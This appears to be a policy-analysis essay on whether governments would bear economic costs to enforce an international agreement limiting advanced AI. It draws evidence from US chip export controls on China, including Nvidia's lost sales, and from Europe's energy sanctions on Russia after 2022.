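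### What leaders and voters appear to believe

Donald Trump expressed the belief in dominance in September 2026, when he declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He argued that a slowdown would benefit China above all, according to *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’* (2026). His statement followed calls to slow down from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Trump had already told reporters in Ireland that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen", and that winning would help deal with the risks. *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026) reports that he did accept a need for some regulation.

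If Trump meant all this, he holds the dominance belief and largely rejects the catastrophe belief. Yet he was also defending data centres, which 61% of Americans told pollsters they did not want in their communities. His administration had repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites this as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

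The idea did not begin with Trump. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional advisory body, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. A proposal to spend money is better evidence than a slogan, though the commission cannot commit Congress to it. The original Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, a little under 1% of one year's American GDP at the time. Taken literally, the comparison implies a stake of about 1 or more, but it falls far short of proving a stake of 20.

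Evidence about Chinese leaders is thinner. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they think China's public statements and actions do not clearly show that it wants to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of China racing for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those actors sell AI and would profit from a race. Xi's appeals for coordination and human control are consistent with this view, but a government that is behind also has strong reason to recommend restraint and keep quiet about its ambitions.

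On the other side, Roussel and colleagues note that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Wu runs a company, so his announcement doesn't establish what China's leadership thinks. The safest conclusion is that the leadership's public conduct shows no strong belief in dominance. Rendall and colleagues warn that China might nonetheless feel compelled to race if the American account of a race takes hold. American talk of winning could thus raise what a future target of enforcement believes is at stake.

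The catastrophe belief has supporters in Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. Nobody who expected the leading country to rule the others would willingly propose these restrictions for their own country alone. But the bill had not become law by early December, and its two sponsors do not speak for the government.

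The public is more worried than the president. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought development was too slow. A Quinnipiac poll in September, reported in Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), found that 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes another poll in which 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would someday "destroy humanity".

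These answers show that the catastrophe belief is common, but they show almost nothing about cost tolerance. Respondents give up nothing by expressing concern, and someone who rarely thinks about AI may still answer "somewhat concerned." A person might also say that AI is moving too fast because of jobs or electricity bills. That person could see a domestic halt as a saving, whereas sanctions on a major supplier would raise prices. If sanctions cost the United States 2% of GDP, the loss would be roughly $600 billion a year, or about $1,800 for each resident. To give a government much idea of what voters would bear, a poll would have to include a figure of that kind and say how many years the loss would last.

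### A plan for middle powers

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes that countries other than the superpowers do the enforcing. It argues that these countries cannot win a race to superintelligence and that none of them can stop it alone. This leaves them with the "Vassal's Wager", in which a country allies itself with a superpower and hopes that the superpower respects its sovereignty after winning. Even a country that backs the winner loses this wager if the winner loses control of its AI. The paper therefore proposes that these countries join forces to prevent anyone, including the United States and China, from building superintelligence.

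Members would ban exports of AI-related hardware and software to outsiders and restrict imports of their AI services. As an outsider's research became more dangerous, the penalties would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally full economic isolation. The agreement would set the triggers in advance so that the outsider knew what to expect, and all members would act together so that it could not easily retaliate against just one of them. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence.

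The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. The European Union, Japan and Britain together produce roughly a quarter of world GDP but have less than a tenth of the world's people, so a coalition built around them would need India or many poorer countries to meet the population threshold. If the members included the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, they could deny both superpowers machines, chips and memory that are very hard to replace. Fully isolating the superpowers would be harder, because the members would give up their two largest outside markets at once.

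For most of them, only a strong belief in catastrophe could justify such losses, though fear of permanent subjection to either superpower might add to the motivation. A merely uneasy member would be easy to buy off. Washington could bypass the coalition and offer each government its own trade deal or security guarantee, and Beijing has its own methods. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, criticises a similar plan as an all-in strategy with no way out and large rewards for defection. The problem in the ten-partner example would be worse here, because the target could offer each government a bribe on top of what it would save by staying out.

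The plan's designers concede that it could fail if it starts too late. Once a superpower thinks superintelligence is close, it may accept "staggering temporary costs" for a chance of total victory, and even complete isolation may not stop it. They hope to act early, when the superpowers' stakes are lower, and to attract more members until one superpower joins and leaves the other exposed. But the middle powers may not be frightened enough to act that early, and the rapid progress that persuaded them of the danger could also persuade the superpowers that dominance was within reach.

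### Would a lead in AI really be decisive?

All the large numbers attached to the dominance belief depend on the assumption that winning the race brings lasting power. As Amadori and colleagues reconstruct the argument, AI systems take over AI research, so the country with the best AI also improves fastest and its lead keeps growing. That country turns its lead into weapons and defences that no rival can match. It then disarms the others, or threatens to, and shuts down their AI programmes for good.

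In Perry World House's essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon disputes the military steps in the argument that advanced AI would bring dominance. He argues that North Korea has 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Even spectacular economic growth in another country would not change this. To escape the threat of nuclear retaliation, a state with advanced AI would need either to destroy a rival's whole arsenal in a first strike or to build a nearly perfect defence.

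Fearon thinks a disarming first strike and a perfect missile defence are both unlikely. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at about the same time, through thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse together. If an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 independent targets, its chance of destroying them all is only 37%. Better AI might raise the chance for each target to 99.99%, which would raise the chance of destroying them all to 99%. But Fearon argues that no one could know the true figure without a real test, and an attacker who was wrong could lose several cities. A rival could get around a perfect missile defence by smuggling small nuclear devices into the country beforehand.

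Rendall and colleagues report that others doubt an earlier step in the argument, expecting espionage to make any lead short-lived. Rendall and colleagues are less persuaded by Fearon's case. They suggest that guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon himself admits he has no good answer if AI could manipulate the people who control the weapons.

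Fearon's argument is persuasive against confident predictions of conquest, at least for AI that resembles what engineers can now imagine. It is less persuasive against a milder form of dominance, in which the leader controls the most valuable industries and others must accept its terms. It does not address the belief in catastrophe, and Fearon says he has no considered view on AI escaping human control.

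However, a frightened government will act on what it believes about the technology, whether or not it is right. Miles Brundage, in the same Perry World House collection, warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent, even if its information was incomplete. Sanctions require much less conviction than war. A target that wrongly expects dominance will defend its 20 as stubbornly as one that is right.

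But if perception drives policy, doubts about AI dominance do too. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see concrete evidence, which would keep the perceived stakes low on both sides. Fearon's reasoning could have a similar effect on generals who trust their submarines as a deterrent. A government confident that its deterrent would survive has less to fear from a rival's lead and less to gain from its own, so it would sacrifice less to enforce an agreement or to break one.

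## What the United States has paid to restrict AI chips to China

Two American administrations have said that the country must lead in AI, and since October 2022 both have restricted sales of the chips that China would need to overtake it. American companies lost business as a result. How much they lost, and when the government eased the restrictions, roughly show how much a government that calls AI leadership vital will give up for it.

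### Four years of tightening and loosening

The Biden administration announced the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. They stopped sales of advanced chips and the machines for making them to China, barred Americans from supporting Chinese chip development, and covered foreign products made with American technology. Wilse-Samson's *High Technology Competition* recounts that Nvidia could no longer ship its A100 and H100 chips to China. Brookings' *Export Controls and US-China Technology Competition in an Interdependent World* (2024) traces the policy to security officials' worries about China's rising technological capabilities. The pandemic had also shown how much harm a long interruption of East Asian chip supplies could do.

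Nvidia then designed slower chips that fell just within the limits. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, tightened the limits to cover those chips in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The change was meant to close loopholes and keep China from getting chips "critical for military advantage", according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

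In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration extended licensing to most of the world through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule capped the number of AI chips most countries could receive but exempted a group of allies, according to Export Compliance Daily. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it. After industry and American allies protested, the Trump administration said that month that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It promised a replacement but took eighteen months to issue one. In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

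The United States changed its policy on Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made mainly for the Chinese market, within months. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China, and in August it granted some licenses. In November it suspended for a year a rule, then about six weeks old, that had extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it (Federal Register, 2025). The suspension was part of a truce in which China paused its newest mineral controls.

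Until January 2026, the Commerce Department presumed that it would refuse any license to sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with a case-by-case review. Exporters had to show that the sales would not delay orders from American customers, and a laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. A seller's shipments of a given chip to China could not exceed half of what it had shipped to customers in the United States. Newer and faster chips remained off limits.

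From December 2025 to May 2026, the department approved the export of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, about a quarter of the 3.4 million requested. The buyers included Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all of which are on a Pentagon list of companies it believes the Chinese military backs. These figures come from a congressional committee and appear in Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). However, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", so they do not show how many chips arrived.

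The Commerce Department most recently tightened the controls with a rule released on 16 November 2026, as Trump set off for his meeting with Xi. It took effect three days later. Before the rule, Chinese companies that could not buy leading chips could still rent them in data centres abroad. Exporters now need a license to supply a data centre anywhere if they know that it will provide more than a set amount of compute to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. They also need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, where the department saw a high risk that the chips would be diverted to China.

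The set amount is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it handles. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s. Those chips would take about a month to reach the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". Washington can't easily remove chips from a data centre in Malaysia, so it threatens to withhold future shipments. American companies with data centres in the five named countries are exempt from the new requirement there. Systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts can also be exempt if their operators meet reporting conditions, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip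 Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The new rule also formally rescinded most of Biden's global rule.

### What the controls cost American companies

The cost of the April 2025 H20 decision is the easiest to estimate. Nvidia (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it no longer needed. It was also unable to ship $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter, about 5% of what it would otherwise have sold, and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next quarter, or about 15%. Together, these actual and expected losses are about $10.5 billion, or 0.035% of American GDP, taking GDP as $30 trillion. This total excludes the $4.5 billion charge because much of it is the cost of chips whose lost sales are already counted.

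The best longer-term guide is how much of Nvidia's revenue came from customers headquartered in China. The amounts below are from edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, which reproduces part of Nvidia's annual report.

| Nvidia's financial year ending | Revenue from Chinese customers | Total revenue | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% |
| January 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% |
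| January 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% |

Nvidia's sales to Chinese customers doubled in the year after the United States tightened its controls in 2023, because Nvidia could still sell them weaker chips. The Chinese share of its sales fell in the last year. If that share had stayed at 19%, Nvidia would have sold about $27 billion more, which is 11% of what its total sales would have been and 0.09% of US GDP.

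Even that probably overstates what Washington chose to give up. Nvidia sold only about $60 million of H20s under the August licenses. By early 2026 it had made nothing from the H200 program and did not know whether China would let the chips in, according to Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*. Beijing was therefore responsible for part of the shortfall. Because AI chips were scarce everywhere, Nvidia could also use some of the capacity meant for China to supply other customers.

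Nvidia has hardly suffered overall. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to October 2026, about double the figure a year earlier. Its forecast for the following quarter was $130 billion, which included no revenue from data-centre computing in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The H20 charge, which looked alarming in 2025, was about 7% of Nvidia's profit for the October 2026 quarter.

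Other suppliers may have fared worse. Federal Reserve economists Crosignani and Silva studied American suppliers affected by export controls on selected Chinese firms. The suppliers stopped selling to those firms, as the government intended, but struggled to find new customers at home or in friendly countries. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing fell. In the twenty days after the government imposed controls, their shares did 2.5% worse than a standard model predicted, a loss of $130 billion in market value, according to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog. The average supplier lost $857 million (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Have Real Costs for U.S. Companies, Report Finds*).

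This $130 billion is the largest measured cost, at about 0.4% of GDP. Share prices reflect all the future profits investors expect, so the figure is closer to many years of losses counted at once than to one year's lost sales. The study also covers technologies other than AI chips.

Critics of the controls have produced larger annual figures. A Fox News opinion column put American chipmakers' losses at $50 billion in sales and $35 billion in profit a year, and called this a "Doomer Tax". *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) estimated that American firms would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year of a complete cutoff from China, which would go far beyond any break that has happened. Long wrote it for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that wants the controls kept to a minimum.

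| Estimate | Amount | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's lost H20 sales over two quarters | $10.5 billion | 0.035% |
| Nvidia's shortfall in China, year to January 2026 | $27 billion | 0.09% |
| Fox News column, sales lost each year | $50 billion | 0.17% |
| Long, first year of a complete break | $77 billion | 0.26% |
| Crosignani and Silva, one-off fall in market value | $130 billion | 0.43% |

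The loss to the American economy is somewhat smaller than the sales figures, because part of the price of an Nvidia chip goes to factories in Taiwan and memory makers in South Korea. Even without adjusting for this, each of these estimates is below half a percent of one year's GDP.

### Research budgets and allied firms

Even a small loss of sales could do lasting damage if it reduced spending on research. Chip companies have high fixed costs. *Collateral Damage*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that American semiconductor firms spent nearly $50 billion on capital in 2022. Selling more chips spreads these costs over more units and leaves more money for the next design. Chinese chipmakers would gain scale from the customers that American firms had to turn away, according to Asia Times.

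This harm is hard to find so far. Another CSIS study, *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, examined research spending, patent filings and earnings calls since 2017 at 30 leading chip companies in the United States and allied countries, and found no substantial evidence that the controls had harmed innovation. Nvidia's research spending fell from 9.9% to 8.6% of revenue in the year to January 2026, but rose from about $12.9 billion to $18.6 billion because revenue grew so fast. Had Nvidia earned the missing $27 billion and spent the same proportion on research, it would have spent another $2.3 billion. This loss is real but modest for a company that returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in a single quarter. The AI boom may, however, be hiding damage that would show in a weaker market.

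The effect on allied firms depends on whether their governments join the controls. In Long's model, these firms mostly benefit. South Korean companies gain about $21 billion in sales, European ones $15 billion, Taiwanese ones $14 billion and Japanese ones $12 billion, while mainland Chinese companies gain only $9 billion. About four fifths of the business that American firms lost would therefore go to companies in friendly countries. Washington has pressed those countries to forgo this business, especially sales of chipmaking equipment. ASML has been unable to sell its most advanced lithography machines to China since 2019, but its sales of older machines to China rose for a time because Chinese chipmakers were stocking up. The early controls therefore cost ASML less than one would expect from the list of banned products, although later ones could cost it more.

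### What Washington's choices imply about its beliefs

One explanation for the controls is that American leaders thought the stakes were high enough to accept losses. Administrations of both parties have kept the controls in some form, and Morrison Foerster, a law firm that advises companies subject to them, sees an uneven but clear expansion since 2022. The United States has also mostly acted as if it wants to keep the chips from China rather than pressure it to change its behavior. It has not said what China could do to have the controls lifted, and the latest rule took effect on publication, which left little time to stockpile.

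But the costs were low enough that a government could justify them without believing in lasting dominance. In the two-threshold model, if the controls cost 0.1% of GDP a year and held back a fifth of China's programme, any stake above 0.5 would be enough. A government might have a stake that size just because it wanted to keep better weapons and codebreaking from a military rival, which is close to the reason officials gave in 2023. If the controls held back only a twentieth of the programme, the stake would have to exceed 2, still far below the 20 used earlier for a government that expects the winner to dominate.

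A government with a stake of 20 would also have imposed these controls, so they are weak evidence of how high the US stake was. The sales that Washington allowed are better evidence. If the 879,000 approved chips each cost about as much as an H100 did in 2025, the sales would be worth around $27 billion, or 0.09% of GDP. A government with a stake of 20 would find it worthwhile to refuse them if that held China's programme back by just half of one percent. If the chips were as fast as H100s, they could together perform 10^24 operations in under forty minutes, though in practice many companies would share them.

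Officials may have had other reasons to approve the sales, such as expecting Beijing to block the chips or wanting to preserve the trade truce. The government also stood to collect a 25% tariff on each H200 when it entered the United States for testing. But someone who believed these chips might determine which country dominated the world would be unlikely to approve their sale for the sake of a truce or tariff revenue.

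The remaining explanation, which fits the dates well, is that Washington accepted costs only until companies or China pushed back. The Trump administration dropped the global licensing rule after industry and allies protested, allowed H20 sales about four months after restricting them, and suspended the blacklist rule after China threatened to withhold minerals.

The tightening of November 2026 may not contradict this, because it came after the main opponent of tighter controls had lost influence. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned days earlier after reports of an affair with a woman who had worked at Megaspeed. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, has come under scrutiny over whether it illegally diverted chips to China. It says that it complies with all applicable laws, including American export controls. Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department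 official, told Reuters that Huang had been a key driver of the argument for selling to China and that the revelations had called that argument into question. China's progress in AI can hardly have changed much in those few days. If Huang's loss of influence made the rule possible, then company pressure had been holding it back.

The record best fits a government that puts some value on slowing China but will give up much of the benefit when the burden or the opposition grows. This judgment concerns policy as a whole. Individual officials may believe the stakes are much higher and have been overruled.

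### The argument for selling

A state that sees high stakes in AI dominance may still have reason to sell chips to a rival. Huang lobbied Trump to let Nvidia ship some chips directly to China, arguing that American companies competing abroad would help hold off Chinese ones, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole*. The fuller argument is that Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia's chips will write their software for them, remain dependent on an American supplier, and help pay for the next generation of American chips. If they are cut off, they will have to buy from Chinese chipmakers, who will use the revenue to improve and may eventually compete with Nvidia everywhere.

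Someone who believes that the leading country in AI will dominate can accept every step of this argument. The dispute is about whether a ban slows China's programme once its effect on Chinese chipmakers is counted. Suppose the stake is 20. If a ban sets China's programme back by a net twentieth, it is worth 1 to the United States. If it strengthens Chinese chipmakers so much that the programme ends up a twentieth further ahead, it does harm worth 1, before counting lost sales. Raising the stake to 40 doubles both the possible benefit and the possible harm, but does not help determine which one the ban would cause.

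New chip factories take years to build, so if the AI race will be decided in the next two years, the chips denied to China now matter more than any future Chinese competitor. A government that expects the race to last twenty years has more reason to worry about that competitor.

The argument for selling has some weak points. Nvidia would profit from the policy it recommended, and its research budget has grown without much money from China. Chinese dependence on American chips is useful to Washington only if it is prepared to cut off supplies at some point, and each cutoff gives Chinese buyers more reason to look elsewhere. The argument still deserves consideration, because Crosignani and Silva found that Chinese firms under controls tried to compensate by buying from local suppliers and from foreign ones outside the controls.

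The Commerce Department has used nearly the same reasoning for opposite policies. When it opened the way for H200 sales in January, it said the change was necessary "to ensure the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) described the United States as the global leader and committed the country to both spreading American technology and keeping sensitive parts of it from misuse. A government that calls AI leadership vital may therefore either restrict sales or encourage them.

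The November announcement also exposed a split in the administration. It said the Treasury Department and the White House's National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, although Commerce normally drafts such rules. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, called this unprecedented and took it as a sign that Commerce had resisted to the end. Bessent said four agencies had favoured putting Megaspeed on the trade blacklist but Commerce, which was in charge, had not.

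Trump described the disagreement as one between a side that "wants to be friendly with China" and another that wants "a blowup", and said that both views were acceptable. Some of those involved may have been protecting trade or their departments' authority, so treating the split as a debate between two theories of dominance would oversimplify it. But it shows that in the country most often described as racing for AI, the department responsible for the main restriction may not want to impose it.

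### From chip controls to punishing a violation

An AI agreement would change the losses the United States is willing to accept in several ways, some raising them and others lowering them. The chip controls are evidence of what it will accept to deny China technology. They don't punish a broken promise, so they are little evidence of what it would accept to enforce compliance. If China had signed a limit and then broken it, Washington would have a specific demand to make and would have to consider what other members would do if the violation went unpunished. Both could make it willing to lose more than it has lost over chips.

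An agreement would also weaken Huang's argument. Selling chips to a state that is using them for a forbidden training run would aid the violation, even if it increased American market share. A company could still argue that a ban would strengthen Chinese chipmakers, but it would be asking its government to allow sales to a project that the government had declared illegal.

However, the chip controls cost the United States unusually little. The restricted chips have been scarce, and buyers elsewhere wanted them. Most of the losses fell on the shareholders of very profitable companies, and the November rule puts much of the new burden on data centres in five foreign countries while sparing American ones. The controls have not raised the price of imports for voters. Stopping imports from China, or losing Chinese minerals in retaliation, would hurt far more people. The chip controls do not show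 that an American government would accept a loss of 2% of GDP, which would be more than twenty times Nvidia's shortfall in China.

The controls have also been easy to reverse. Officials could license the H20 in August after restricting it in April without admitting that a violation had gone unpunished. If they lifted restrictions on a country that had broken an AI agreement, every other member would learn how long it would have to endure restrictions before they were lifted.

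## What Europe paid to sanction Russia after 2022

When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, European governments faced a harder choice than the American chip controls had posed, because those controls hardly affected voters, while Russian fuel heated European homes and ran factories. According to the European Commission, Russia supplied about 45% of the European Union's gas imports in 2021, 27% of its oil imports and 46% of its coal imports. The EU paid roughly €99 billion for this energy, or about 0.7% of its GDP. This share understates the dependence, since a chemical plant without gas loses output worth many times as much as the gas. Germany, the EU's largest economy, got more than half of its gas from Russia.

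Western governments had threatened severe sanctions for months to try to deter the invasion, as Drezner recounts in *Lose-Lose*. He thinks the threat failed mainly because control of Ukraine was Vladimir Putin's top strategic priority. But Putin also had reason to doubt how much Europe would give up. French President Emmanuel Macron wanted a separate European dialogue with Moscow, and German Chancellor Olaf Scholz wavered over whether to suspend the new Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline. Europe's need for Russian energy probably convinced Putin that Russia would have the advantage in an economic conflict.

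### Coal first, gas last

In their first sanctions, the EU, the United States and their allies froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves and cut major Russian banks off from SWIFT, the messaging network for international payments. But the EU left Gazprombank connected because its members paid for Russian gas through it.

In April 2022 the EU banned Russian coal, with a wind-down period until August. In June it agreed to ban seaborne crude oil, but only from 5 December, and refined products from February 2023. Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic could keep buying crude through the Druzhba pipeline, and Bulgaria obtained an exemption for its refinery. The EU did not ban pipeline gas in 2022. It generally acted first on the fuels that were easiest to replace. Ships can bring coal and oil from other continents, but many pipeline customers had no connection to another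 supplier.

Also in December 2022, the G7 group of rich democracies, the EU and Australia capped the price of Russian crude at $60 a barrel. Their shipping and insurance companies could serve only cargoes sold at or below that price. According to Drezner, the cap was meant to keep Russian oil on the market while cutting Russia's profits. The US State Department later said it had no "strategic interest in reducing the global supply of energy". In 2023 the EU imported record amounts of Russian liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas cooled to a liquid so that ships can carry it.

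Lithuania stopped importing Russian gas for its own use at the beginning of April 2022. It saw Russia as a direct threat, and it could act on that view because it had opened an LNG terminal in 2014. Hungary, which depended more on pipelines and was much less alarmed, resisted nearly every energy measure. The contrast fits the idea that higher perceived stakes make states more willing to bear costs, but the alarmed countries had also spent years reducing the cost of giving up Russian energy, so the two effects are hard to separate.

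### The losses Europe chose and those Russia imposed

Russia itself cut off most of the gas that Europe lost in 2022. Recitals in *Regulation (EU) 2026/261 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) give the EU's official account. Gazprom, the state-controlled exporter, left its large storage sites in the EU unusually empty before the invasion. From March 2022 Russia halted or reduced deliveries to one member state after another. It cut the flow through Nord Stream 1, the main pipeline to Germany, in stages and stopped it entirely by early September. Prices rose to as much as eight times the average of previous years, and eleven member states declared an energy crisis level.

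A rough estimate of the loss from higher gas prices helps compare the chosen and imposed losses. The EU imported about 3,500 terawatt-hours of gas a year, so each €10 increase in the price per megawatt-hour cost it about €35 billion, or 0.2% of GDP. In 2022 the benchmark price averaged over €100 per megawatt-hour above its usual level in the 2010s. The loss would have been a little over 2% of GDP if importers had paid the whole increase, or a little over 1% if they had paid only half because of older contracts. Some of the price increase came before the invasion.

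The cost of the oil embargo is harder to estimate, because oil was cheaper when the embargo began than on the eve of the invasion. If the embargo kept the price $5 a barrel higher than it would otherwise have been, it would have cost the EU, which imports around 10 million barrels a day, about $18 billion a year. Exporters lost more, as the EU's sales of goods to Russia fell from €89 billion in 2021 to €38 billion in 2023. The *Financial Times* also counted at least €100 billion of losses on European companies' Russian operations by August 2023. Some companies left by choice, while Moscow seized the assets of others.

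| Loss | Who caused it | Rough share of EU GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Oil embargo, if it added $5 a barrel | European governments | 0.1% a year |
| Fall in exports to Russia by 2023 | Mostly European governments and companies | 0.3% a year |
| Companies' losses on Russian operations | Both sides | 0.6%, once |
| Dearer gas imports in 2022 | Mostly Russia | 1% to 2% |

The export figure overstates the loss, since companies found other customers for some of the goods. Even so, the losses the EU chose to bear come to something like half a percent of its GDP a year, several times Nvidia's shortfall in China as a share of the American economy. Russia imposed losses on the EU that were two to four times larger.

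The costs Europe chose and the costs Russia imposed on it are not entirely separate, because European governments knew when they imposed sanctions and armed Ukraine that Russia might retaliate. When it did, European support for Ukraine continued unimpeded, and Drezner judges that the EU resisted economic pressure as firmly as Russia did. The EU was therefore a target of economic pressure as well as a sender, and it tolerated higher costs as a target than it volunteered to bear as a sender.

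There are several possible reasons. A government that gives in to a rival's pressure invites more of it, as the conflict expectations argument holds. Conceding might also have gained Europe little, since few governments still trusted Gazprom to keep supplying gas. And ministers could blame Putin for high bills in the autumn of 2022, but would have taken the blame themselves if they had ordered an embargo.

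### Forecasts of a cut-off

German leaders could have accepted a larger loss in the spring of 2022 by immediately stopping energy imports from Russia, and economists told them roughly how large it might be. *What if? The Economic Effects for Germany of a Stop of Energy Imports from Russia* (Bachmann, Baqaee et al., 2022) estimated a short-run cost of between 0.5% and 3% of GDP. Three per cent was about €1,300 per resident.

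The first estimate came from a model of trade among 40 countries and 30 industries, which traced how a shortage in one industry would affect the others and put the loss well below 1%. The second treated the whole economy as a single producer that combines gas with everything else, and calculated the effect of having 30% less gas. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can replace gas with other inputs as it becomes scarce. If gas accounts for 1% of costs, output falls by only 2.3% with an elasticity of 0.1, which is still very low, by about 15% with an elasticity of 0.04, and by 30% if producers can't replace any of the gas.

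The dispute was largely about this number. Industrial leaders argued that a glassworks or an ammonia plant cannot run without gas, which is often true of a single plant in the short run. Bachmann and colleagues replied that an economy has other ways to adjust, such as importing ammonia or burning coal in power stations. Forecasts of larger losses assumed less flexibility or added knock-on effects. Germany's leading economic institutes jointly estimated in April 2022 that an immediate stop to Russian gas would cost €220 billion over two years, more than 6.5% of annual output. Tom Krebs of the University of Mannheim put the first-year loss at 3% to 8%, and at up to 12% if falling demand made it worse. Scholz said the mathematical models did not really work, called it irresponsible to rely on them, and ruled out an embargo.

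Russia then cut off most of its gas supply to Europe anyway. EU gas consumption between August 2022 and March 2023 was about 18% below the average for the same months in the previous five years. In Germany, output in energy-intensive industries dropped by about a fifth, but industrial output as a whole held up better. German GDP grew by between 1% and 2% in 2022 and shrank by less than 1% in 2023. Two of the original forecasters, Benjamin Moll and Moritz Schularick, reviewed the episode with Georg Zachmann in *The Power of Substitution* (2023) and concluded that the economy had adapted much as forecast.

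That conclusion is fair as a reply to predictions of collapse, but it is less secure as evidence that the 0.5% to 3% range was right. The range measured the loss compared with what would have happened otherwise, not the fall from the previous year. In January 2022 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected Germany to grow by 3.8% that year and 2.5% the next. By 2023 the economy was about 4% to 5% smaller than that growth would have made it. Higher interest rates and weak demand from China explain part of the gap, though exactly how much is unknown. The actual cut-off was also gentler than the one assumed in forecasts of its effects. It came in stages, Germany had filled more than four fifths of its gas storage by the time Nord Stream 1 stopped, and the winter was mild, so a sudden halt in April might have cost more.

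The EU's GDP grew by about 3.5% in 2022 and by about half a percent in 2023, so the recitals of the European Union's regulation are too strong for the EU as a whole when they describe "a deep economic crisis with negative growth rates in many Member States". The damage was clearer in prices. Inflation in the euro area peaked at 10.6% in October 2022, and in Estonia it reached about 25% that summer. German wages bought 4% less in 2022 than a year earlier.

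### Who paid the bills

European governments helped voters bear these prices. Between September 2021 and mid-2023, EU governments allocated or earmarked about €540 billion to protect households and businesses from energy costs, according to *National fiscal policy responses to the energy crisis*, a running count by the Brussels think tank Bruegel. This comes to some €1,200 per resident, or about 3.4% of one year's GDP. Germany accounted for €158 billion.

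Because these sums moved the cost of expensive gas from energy bills to the public debt, and thus partly to future taxpayers, they are not an additional loss. Governments began paying before the invasion, when prices were already climbing, and they did not spend everything they had earmarked. Still, Germany set aside more for relief than the roughly €110 billion that Bachmann and colleagues had given as the worst case for an embargo.

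The subsidies show that European governments were willing to accept large losses, but many evidently doubted that voters would accept them directly. A state that can borrow cheaply can therefore sustain sanctions for longer than its households' patience would suggest, while one with high debts or expensive credit might not. Europe's governments had already borrowed heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates were rising by the time they announced the largest subsidy packages.

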